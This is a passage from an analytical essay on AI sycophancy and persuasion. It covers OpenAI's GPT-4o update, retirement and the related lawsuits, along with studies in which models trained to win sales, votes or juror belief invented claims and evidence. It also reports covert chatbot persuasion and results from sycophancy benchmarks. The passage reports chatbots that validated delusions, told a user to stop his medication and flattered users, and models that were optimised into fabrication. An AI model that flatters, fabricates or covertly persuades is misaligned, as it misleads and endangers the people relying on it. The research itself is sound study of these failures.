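In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was less agreeable, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This time, users complained that they had lost a model they liked. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers. It did so within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

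OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these users had wanted more time to move their work, especially creative work, to the new model. They also preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Neither reason is a request for false statements. The training experiments showed that a model can be both warm and accurate, and someone midway through writing a novel has an ordinary reason to object when their software changes overnight. But some people had also become attached to a model known for pleasing its users, and few of them would have known which of its answers were wrong.

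OpenAI says the feedback from these protests "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had an improved personality and new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Commercial pressure was also growing. The company declared an internal "code orange" in October 2025 and a "code red" in December, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

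The protesters were not typical of ChatGPT's users. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who did not choose their model, preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o. A company can therefore lose the loyalty of a small group by replacing a model that most people would be content to give up. The small group is more vocal, and in this case its members were paying customers.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Most people had moved on, but the figure understates how many would have chosen GPT-4o if they could, because only paying subscribers could select the restored model. OpenAI had reported 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that total would be half a million people, although fewer people use ChatGPT on a given day.

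Customers with business and education plans kept access to GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The model's retirement from ChatGPT did not affect the API, the service through which other companies build a model into their products, so developers who wanted GPT-4o's manner could still offer it to the public.

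### Crises and lawsuits

The Times also reported on people whose delusions had grown during long conversations with ChatGPT. Georgetown Law summarises several of these cases. One man came to suspect that he was living in a false reality, and the chatbot told him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication. Another, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, became romantically attached to the chatbot. His behaviour became erratic, and he died after charging at police officers with a knife. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working to reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce "existing, negative behavior".

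In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, sued OpenAI and Altman over their son's suicide. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn, according to MLex's *OpenAI*. On 6 November, two legal organisations filed seven more suits on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. These suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. This account of the seven suits comes from 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese record of corporate conduct that draws on an Associated Press story. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

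One of the November suits concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that his parents allege ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. Their claim is about the model itself, which had been available for almost a year before the April update. Tech Justice Law Project, one of the organisations representing the families, likewise writes in its *Case Update* that the families all allege GPT-4o is a defective product.

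The April update was fully available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most conversations that went on for months. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, more than three months after OpenAI withdrew the update. His family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If sycophancy contributed to cases like this one, it came from a version that OpenAI considered normal.

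A judge in San Francisco agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve of the suits, including the Raines'. In the petition attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers list "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" among the features they say fostered dependency. They also list the chatbot's memory, human-like manner and constant availability, and the way it prolongs conversations. The order covers only how the courts would handle the cases and contains no finding that any of these features harmed anyone.

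A separate suit over the deaths of Soelberg and his mother is in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Seeborg to halt it in favour of the state proceedings, but he refused. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that one of his reasons was that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. Evidence of what OpenAI knew about sycophancy, and when, could affect whether it is liable. Georgetown Law had asked for internal reports and messages on this subject in July 2025.

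Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed suits on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite sycophancy as evidence that the company worked to manipulate users and increase engagement. The states also argue that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable, and their examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The cases therefore cover ordinary misinformation as well as delusions and self-harm.

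One of the private suits filed on the same day concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, his father says ChatGPT convinced the boy that someone with his character was bound to suffer. By the father's count, the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for a good life) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The chatbot may have been repeating a troubled boy's own idea back to him with more authority. Only the full conversations could show whether it did, and whether it ever challenged the idea.

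No single case here can show how often sycophancy causes a crisis. Among hundreds of millions of users, some would have become seriously ill during the same months without a chatbot, and people who are becoming ill may use chatbots more. Measuring the effect would require a comparison with similar people who used a less agreeable model or no chatbot. The transcripts can still show whether ChatGPT endorsed a dangerous belief that it should have questioned, which would be a failure even if the person would have come to harm anyway.

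The cases also resemble the harm to a vulnerable minority in Williams and colleagues' simulations, which an A/B test like OpenAI's would miss. But the model in those simulations learned to treat vulnerable users differently from others, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o did so. A model that validated everybody equally could have caused the same harm, because most people do not ask a chatbot to confirm a delusion.

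### How far the thumbs ratings were to blame

OpenAI's "early assessment" of the April update was that several changes "may have played a part" in making the model more sycophantic. It said that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. People often cite the update as proof that training on thumbs-up ratings makes a model sycophantic, but that is a stronger claim than OpenAI made, and other causes are also possible.

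| Possible cause | Reason to suspect it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward based on thumbs ratings | OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable answers | No published comparison with and without it |
| Other changes to training | OpenAI says they helped to weaken the primary reward signal | OpenAI has not given their separate effects |
| Memory of past conversations | OpenAI has seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases | OpenAI has no evidence of a broad effect |
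| System prompt | A designer at OpenAI said it had unintended effects | OpenAI's longer account does not list it as a cause |
| Earlier training on head-to-head choices | The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI used them | They would explain earlier sycophancy better than a sudden increase |

The designer, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote on X that the update had "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI reduced much of the problem on Sunday night by changing these instructions, so the original ones may have caused part of it. But new instructions can also suppress a habit that a model acquired in training, so the quick improvement does not prove that the original instructions were at fault. OpenAI evidently thought that changing the instructions was not enough, because it then replaced the model as well.

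Memory could have contributed without any change to the reward. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments, a short profile of the user was enough to increase inappropriate agreement, and a chatbot that remembers someone's hopes and opinions has more to agree with. But if memory were the main cause, new users with no stored memories should have seen little change.

OpenAI was well placed to distinguish between these explanations. It could have trained the same update without the thumbs reward and run both versions through the same sycophancy test, with the same system prompt and no stored memories. If the version without the reward had been just as sycophantic, the reward would not have been the cause. When Georgetown Law reviewed the episode three months later, OpenAI had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them.

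The evidence on the release decision is much clearer. OpenAI's own experts had doubts about the model, but the company says it went ahead with the launch because the people who tried the model had responded well. User approval therefore helped a more sycophantic model reach the public, whether or not the thumbs reward had also helped make it sycophantic.

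## Training models to win sales, votes and attention

A *deployer* is a person or organisation that uses a language model to serve or reach an audience, such as a shop, a political campaign or an influencer. The deployer wants the audience to buy, vote or press "like", and may gain if the audience believes something false. The people who rated ChatGPT's answers had asked the questions, but a deployer's audience did not ask for the message and often cannot check it quickly.

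In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win sales, votes and attention. The title refers to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (Language Log, *Moloch's bargain*). There, Moloch, an ancient god said to demand child sacrifice, represents competition that forces everyone into a race to the bottom. El and Zou argue that competing for audiences similarly makes language models more successful but less honest and less safe.

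### Choosing winners with a simulated audience

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source.

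For each training item, the model wrote two messages, with some reasoning before each. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character saw both messages but not the reasoning, wrote down some thoughts and chose one message.

The first training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, discards the losing message and trains the model to imitate the winner. If *a* is the source material, *m* is the winning message with its reasoning, and π is the probability that the model gives to a text, training minimises

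L₁ = −E[log π(m | a)]

where E is the average over the training items. The second method, *text feedback*, also trains the model to predict what the audience thought. With *t₁* to *t₂₀* as the 20 written reactions and *m₁* and *m₂* as the two messages, it minimises

L₂ = L₁ − λ E[Σ log π(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

where λ, the weight on this extra task, was 1. The idea is that a written reaction can show which part of a pitch worked, while a bare choice cannot. Each training run took only an hour or two on a single processor, so even a small business could afford one.

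El and Zou then had the simulated audience choose between messages from the trained and untrained models. The table shows how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's share of wins was.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +0.1 | +0.5 | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Elections | +2.4 | +3.0 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
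| Social media | +5.4 | +7.5 | +2.8 | +2.4 |

GPT-4o checked the messages for each kind of misconduct using a separate question, called a *probe*. The next table gives the percentage of messages it flagged from the untrained model, the model after rejection fine-tuning and the model after text feedback, in that order.

| Misconduct | What GPT-4o looked for | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Support for unfair or deceptive business conduct | 0.91 / 1.43 / 1.27 | 2.28 / 2.41 / 2.60 |
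| Disinformation (elections) | Numbers that are not in the source | 5.70 / 6.97 / 7.23 | 5.08 / 6.41 / 6.41 |
| Populism (elections) | Charged phrases such as "take back" | 26.69 / 30.01 / 29.87 | 23.02 / 24.45 / 24.97 |
| Disinformation (social media) | Numbers that are not in the source | 1.66 / 3.97 / 4.79 | 7.78 / 6.64 / 5.53 |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | Praise for dangerous or illegal acts | 1.60 / 1.69 / 1.86 | 0.98 / 1.24 / 1.37 |

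Misconduct increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons with an untrained model. The largest relative increase was 188.6%, in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. But Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, although its posts also became more popular with the simulated audience.

"Disinformation" here has a narrow meaning, so a false claim without a number passes the check and a true figure that the model remembered from elsewhere fails it. Populism is a style of politics and need not involve any false statement. People labelled 20 messages for each probe and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of them, except for unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16. This agreement is reasonable, but 20 messages are too few to measure the error rate of a probe that flags only 1% or 2% of messages.

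### How much of the success came from misconduct

El and Zou write in their abstract that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training runs, as do the figures for elections.

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Harm in the abstract | Harm in the run that produced the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3 (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | Misrepresentation +14.0% (Llama, text feedback) | Misrepresentation +5.7% |
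| Elections | 4.9 (Llama, text feedback) | Disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% (Qwen, rejection fine-tuning) | Disinformation +26.2%, populism +8.5% |
| Social media | 7.5 (Qwen, text feedback) | Disinformation +188.6%, unsafe encouragement +16.3% (same run) | The same |

The abstract that El and Zou presented at ICML 2026, a leading machine learning conference, has the same pairings. Correcting them would not reverse the overall result, though election disinformation would look slightly worse. The units are a bigger problem, because the gains are percentage points above an even split while the harms are relative increases from mostly low starting rates. The 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is only 0.32 percentage points, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. Even that small rise is doubtful, because GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times and in two of those checks flagged 2.54%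 both before and after training.

These extra pitches cannot explain Llama's success. Even if misconduct had raised each pitch's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, together they would have added only 0.16 percentage points to Llama's share of wins, which rose by 5.9 points. The same calculation for disinformation in Qwen's posts gives about 1.6 points out of 7.5. Most of the improvement therefore came from messages without misconduct, unless the probes missed a great deal of it. Qwen's sales pitches also fit poorly with the idea of a bargain in which models become more successful but less honest. Rejection fine-tuning increased their misrepresentation rate by 57%, the largest relative rise for either model in sales, but barely increased their share of wins.

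### A silicone case and two extra deaths

Two of the paper's examples show the misconduct. The first is a sales pitch for a protective case for the Garmin Fenix 5X, a sports watch. The untrained model's pitch did not mention what the case was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, "soft and flexible silicone material". The product description did not mention silicone. The case might be silicone, but the model had no basis for the claim, and a shopper with an allergy or a preference for leather could rely on it.

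The second example is a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that targeted the Hazara Shiite community. The source article reported at least 78 deaths. The untrained model gave no figure. The rejection fine-tuned version correctly wrote that at least 78 people had died and 180 were injured, but the version trained with text feedback gave the death toll as 80. This is misinformation because a reader would take 80 as the reported toll, even though a human writer might have rounded the number in the same way.

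In both cases the untrained model avoided the error by including less detail, while the trained models added details, some of them wrong. If an audience prefers specific messages, training could increase the number of errors even if each detail is as likely to be accurate as before. El and Zou's probes cannot test this because they count the messages that contain an invented number, not how many numbers the messages contain.

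### What the experiment isolates

El and Zou describe their subject as competition, but both messages in each training pair came from the same model, much as a monopolist might test two versions of its own advertisement. The experiment did not vary the number of rivals, and it had no prices, repeat customers or competitors who might expose a false claim. It therefore tests what happens when an audience chooses between messages, which can occur with or without competition.

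The simulated audience saw the two pitches but not the product description, so it could not check their claims and the model faced no penalty for inventing a material. This setup built in the argument's first premise, that people often cannot tell whether an answer is true. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and can punish fabrications.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from the audience's choices. Fine-tuning can alter a model's accuracy whatever the training data, as the experiments with warm and cold replies showed. A model trained on messages picked at random from each pair would show how large this side effect was, but El and Zou did not include one.

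This control seems to matter. If 1.66% of Qwen's posts contain an invented number and it writes two posts about each article, at most about 3.3% of the winning posts would contain one, even if the post with the invented number always won. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on winners, yet Qwen's rate afterwards was 3.97%. Either the starting rate was unusually low in that sample of posts, or the training introduced errors that the audience had not selected.

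There is some evidence that Qwen's starting rate for social media disinformation was unusually low in the first experiment. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Neither audience had influenced the untrained models, so their rates should have been about the same in both experiments. But Qwen's starting rate was 1.66% in the first and 2.70% in the second, while Llama's was 7.78% and then 5.86%. Llama's difference is nearly as large as the fall in its rate after training in the first experiment.

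The trained models won over the second audience at least as well on average, but only two kinds of misconduct clearly increased again. The table gives average relative changes across both models and both training methods.

| Misconduct | Film characters | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Disinformation (elections) | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Populism (elections) | +9.8% | +19.3% |
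| Disinformation (social media) | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | +22.1% | −5.7% |

The 9.2% average for social media disinformation combines a 77.4% rise for Qwen with text feedback and falls in the other three runs. El and Zou conclude that the increases in populism and misrepresentation are robust and that the rest depend on the audience. The evidence supports this for populism, which rose in all eight runs. It is weaker for misrepresentation, which also rose in all eight but often by only a few messages.

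El and Zou checked one result with real people. Participants read pairs of product descriptions, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback, and said which made them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description 520 of 925 times (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The result is less certain than it looks, because El and Zou treated every choice as independent although 38 people were judging the same 49 pairs. If people mostly agreed about which description in a pair was better, the effective sample was much smaller. The check also measured only persuasiveness, so it does not show whether people preferred the descriptions with invented details, or would still have preferred them after learning that the details were invented.

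### Invented evidence in a simulated court

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) measured fabrication more directly in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models played prosecutors in historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, so another language model, acting as auditor, could check whether a prosecutor's claim had any support. The same model also played the juror and reported its probability of convicting. The reward was almost entirely the change in this probability over three rounds of argument.

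The optimisation was much stronger than El and Zou's single round of imitation. With a juror who started at 10%, 100 steps of reinforcement learning increased the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, and from 37 to 86 for Qwen3-8B. The models invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. They also misrepresented real evidence more often and pressed the juror with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". The same models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained for.

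The models did not always recognise their own inventions. In one trial, over the 1804 shooting of a man mistaken for a ghost, a prosecutor falsely claimed that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. Wei and colleagues showed models claims like this with the evidence and asked whether they were true. Versions from later in training accepted more of the same false claims, although the claims those versions invented were easier to spot. Training had therefore made the models more willing to invent claims and worse at distinguishing invention from evidence. In the terms used earlier, some of the result is misinformation that nobody, including the model, had identified as false.

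The tactics most strongly associated with changing the juror's mind included fabrication, misrepresentation and pressure, but also some honest ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for dishonest tactics. Training models to detect fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

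Wei and colleagues used a language model as the juror and chose a setting in which true evidence soon runs out. Once the prosecutor has used everything on the list, any further evidence must be repeated or invented. This helps explain why fabrication grew so much more here than in the sales pitches.

### Persuasive settings and accuracy with real people

Much larger experiments have tested persuasion on people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. They measured persuasion as the change in agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. They also used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

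Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. The most persuasive of eight strategies was telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Averaged across models, this instruction changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made some models less accurate. With this instruction, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another.

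Several changes to the models also affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama models: a reward model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 replies | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Llama models: imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o: March 2025 version instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
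| Llama 405B: instruction to use made-up information | −0.7 points (not significant) | −2.5 points |

The method in the first row is the closest to training on persuasion as a reward. The gain was substantial compared with the starting effect of about 7.3 points that Hackenburg and colleagues report in the accepted manuscript, and the loss of accuracy was small. The method in the second row resembles rejection fine-tuning, but accuracy improved, possibly because some of the conversations came from GPT-4o and the Llama models were therefore imitating a better-informed model. Whether training on winning messages makes a model less accurate may therefore depend on who wrote them.

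The third row shows the largest loss of accuracy. OpenAI released the newer version about a month before the sycophantic update of April 2025. The two versions were about the same size, so the difference in accuracy probably came from post-training. Nobody outside the company knows whether user approval contributed to it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive settings. Such a model would change opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. It would make 22.1 factual claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. A person talking to it would therefore hear between six and seven false claims instead of about one, and about 15 true ones instead of five. Whether they are better informed afterwards depends on which claims they remember and how much the false ones matter.

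### Why more claims persuade, and why more of them are wrong

The number of factual claims a model made was one of the best predictors of how persuasive it was. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this link in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by slowing the models down.

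In most of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people discussed British political issues in writing with either a model or a person, without being told which. The models were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models replied almost instantly with nearly 300. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. The models were then no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them.

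Accuracy seemed to matter little to the listeners. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

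Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making many claims might persuade people. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list is more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The reason for the errors is less certain, but one plausible explanation is that a model arguing for one side uses its best-supported points first and then turns to weaker ones.

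An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a model has ten good points for its side, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and any further point has a 40% chance. If it makes six claims, 10% of them will be wrong on average. If it makes 22, an average of one of the first ten and 4.8 of the other twelve will be wrong, or about 26% of the total. At 0.3 points per claim, the 16 extra claims also make the longer version 4.8 points more persuasive. Rewarding persuasion would therefore favour the longer version, even though false claims persuade no better than true ones.

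Listeners could prevent this by punishing errors. If each false claim they noticed cost the model *c* points, adding a weak claim would change persuasion by an average of

0.3 − 0.4c

This is negative only if *c* exceeds 0.75, so a false claim would have to hurt two and a half times as much as an ordinary claim helps. People who cannot tell which claims are false will not penalise them that heavily.

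The 2025 experiments give some support to this account, in which errors are a by-product of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after adjusting for the total number of claims. Telling Llama 405B to make things up did not make it more persuasive, although this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Wei and colleagues found that fabrication was associated with larger changes of mind. However, they adjusted for the trial, the model and its instructions, but not for the number of claims, so their result does not show that a false claim persuades better than a true one.

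*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports an experiment in which several leading models, with permission to lie, argued either for or against conspiracy theories. Arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. People who talked to a model promoting a conspiracy found it more informative and collaborative than those whose model debunked one, and came away trusting AI more. A company that chose between models using these ratings would prefer the misleading version. But an instruction to use only accurate information made the models much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

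Sales and votes also depend on what people do, which can differ from what they believe. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* that conversations with a model made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effects on actions did not correlate with the effects on attitudes, and providing more information did not explain the effects on actions. Training a model to win signatures or purchases might therefore encourage other tactics, such as asking for a commitment, rather than increase the number of claims it makes and the errors that come with them.

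### Persuasion in everyday use

In the experiments with real people, the researchers paid participants and chose the subject. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the contests with debaters and canvassers five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to a charity. Talking to a model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

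In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot like the commercial ones and paid American voters to use it for whatever they liked. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each person's view of a universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but at the end, one of these groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

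| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The confidence interval for the 1-point change runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true change in support could be zero. The effect was small partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. When the chatbot did mention it, the sentences naming the policy totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who had more of these conversations were no more persuaded.

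Timing probably exaggerates the contrast. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but people might have heard a covert argument weeks before the final survey. Among those who had a chance to discuss basic income in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect of actually hearing a covert argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This is only suggestive, because people who discuss money may differ from those who do not.

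The results apply most directly to a provider that adds a hidden instruction to its chatbot. Velez and colleagues did not train the chatbot to persuade, and a provider that did might have more success. A campaign that messages voters about a candidate does not have to wait for the subject to come up, but voters can ignore the messages.

Covert persuasion also lowered approval of the chatbot. People in that group found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.11 standard deviations on each measure, though they used it about as much as the others during the experiment. Arguing more openly would probably have lowered approval further. Velez and colleagues gave the opening messages from some of the covert conversations to a chatbot with the open persuasion instructions, then scored both sets of replies with a public reward model. The covert replies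 scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training an assistant on user approval would therefore tend to discourage the open arguments that changed people's minds most.

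## Sycophancy and misinformation in models now in use

Few people use a model trained to win votes or sell products, but the general assistants that most people use can still agree with them too readily or tell them something false. The measured rates of both depend heavily on the test, and a bad score does not by itself show that training on approval was the cause.

### Four kinds of sycophancy test

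Most tests put a question to a model in two versions that differ in what the user believes, hopes or says next.

| Test | What the researcher does | What counts as sycophantic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | Adds the user's view, or a biography that implies one | The answer moves towards that view | Hard to separate from reasonable personalisation |
| "Are you sure?" | Challenges the model after it answers | The model drops a correct answer | Any unstable answer fails, whatever the reason |
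| Feedback on one's own work | Says that the user likes or wrote a text | The feedback becomes kinder | Nobody knows the right amount of praise |
| Both sides of one dispute | Tells the story once from each person's side | The model clears both people | The retelling may change more than the narrator |

Batzner and colleagues make the first two criticisms in their review. A model can also do fairly well on one test and badly on another. Naveed and Fain's baseline model, for example, cleared both people in only about a quarter of disputes, but nearly always gave kinder feedback when the user said they liked the work.

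Company rankings are just as unstable. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that SycEval, a test that challenges models on mathematics and medicine, found some sycophancy in 58% of cases. Gemini had the highest rate of the three older models tested, but it was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) explains that ELEPHANT checks whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids giving clear guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem. It has no "are you sure?" stage for open-ended advice.

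The 58% figure is also a poor measure of harm, because it includes cases where the user was right and the model corrected its own mistake. A better measure is the rate of *regressive* sycophancy, in which the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, points out that such tests fix the number of turns, the content of the challenge and whether the challenge names another answer, although each could change the score. It cites an older experiment in which asking only "are you sure?" changed an average of 46% of answers across ten models and seven tasks.

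### Scores for recent models

*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) gives results for five fairly recent models on questions about images, such as mathematics problems and medical slides. The table shows the percentage of answers the models changed under five kinds of pressure, first in a single turn and then over several turns. Most figures have confidence intervals of roughly ±5 percentage points.

| Model | Statement | Belief | Conviction | Authority | Social |
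|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79 / 68 | 30 / 37 | 18 / 24 | 51 / 47 | 39 / 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 / 60 | 36 / 55 | 14 / 42 | 52 / 43 | 38 / 56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31 / 40 | 12 / 19 | 10 / 9 | 18 / 26 | 15 / 24 |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 53 / 31 | 29 / 5 | 25 / 2 | 39 / 1 | 39 / 15 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67 / 58 | 44 / 48 | 53 / 42 | 65 / 57 | 69 / 67 |

A single score for any of these models would mean little. Over several turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave way to conviction three times as often as in a single turn, while Grok 4.2 became much firmer under every kind of pressure. In a single turn, four of the five models gave way most often to a plain statement and least often to conviction. If the models were mainly trying to please, we would expect them to give way more to conviction, since a convinced user would be more disappointed by disagreement. The pattern fits better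 with models treating a confident-looking line in the prompt as information.

These models are smaller or earlier than the companies' best, and it may be unusually easy to make a model doubt its answers to questions about images. In the text-only experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion far more often than Claude Opus 5, so two models from the same company and generation can differ more than most rival companies' models do. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models and found no upward trend on opening advice.

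### Disagreement about what counts

Cheng and Reshidi cite a 2026 survey by Ye and colleagues in which experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem but disagreed substantially about which behaviours count. They also describe a benchmark by Raux and colleagues that scores the substance of an answer separately from its tone. Separating the two would settle some of the disagreement. For example, a reply that opens with "great question" and then corrects the user is sycophantic only in tone and does not misinform the user.

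Other cases are harder to classify. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines what people on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum wrote about sycophancy in the second half of 2025. One user with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT gave them statistics about illnesses whenever they asked, which made the anxiety worse. The user saw this as the chatbot agreeing to everything. But the statistics may have been accurate, and ChatGPT may not have shifted its answers towards anything the user believed. This looks more like a failure of care than sycophancy as defined here.

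Noshin and colleagues also found that some people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation wanted affirmation and felt it helped them. They conclude that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake, but this follows only if "sycophancy" includes comfort as well as false agreement.

Users had their own checks for sycophancy, such as asking a second chatbot, rephrasing the question to see whether the answer changed, or proposing a deliberately bad business idea. These are informal versions of the researchers' tests. They work best for people who already suspect a problem, so they do not help much with errors that nobody notices.

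### Memory and long conversations

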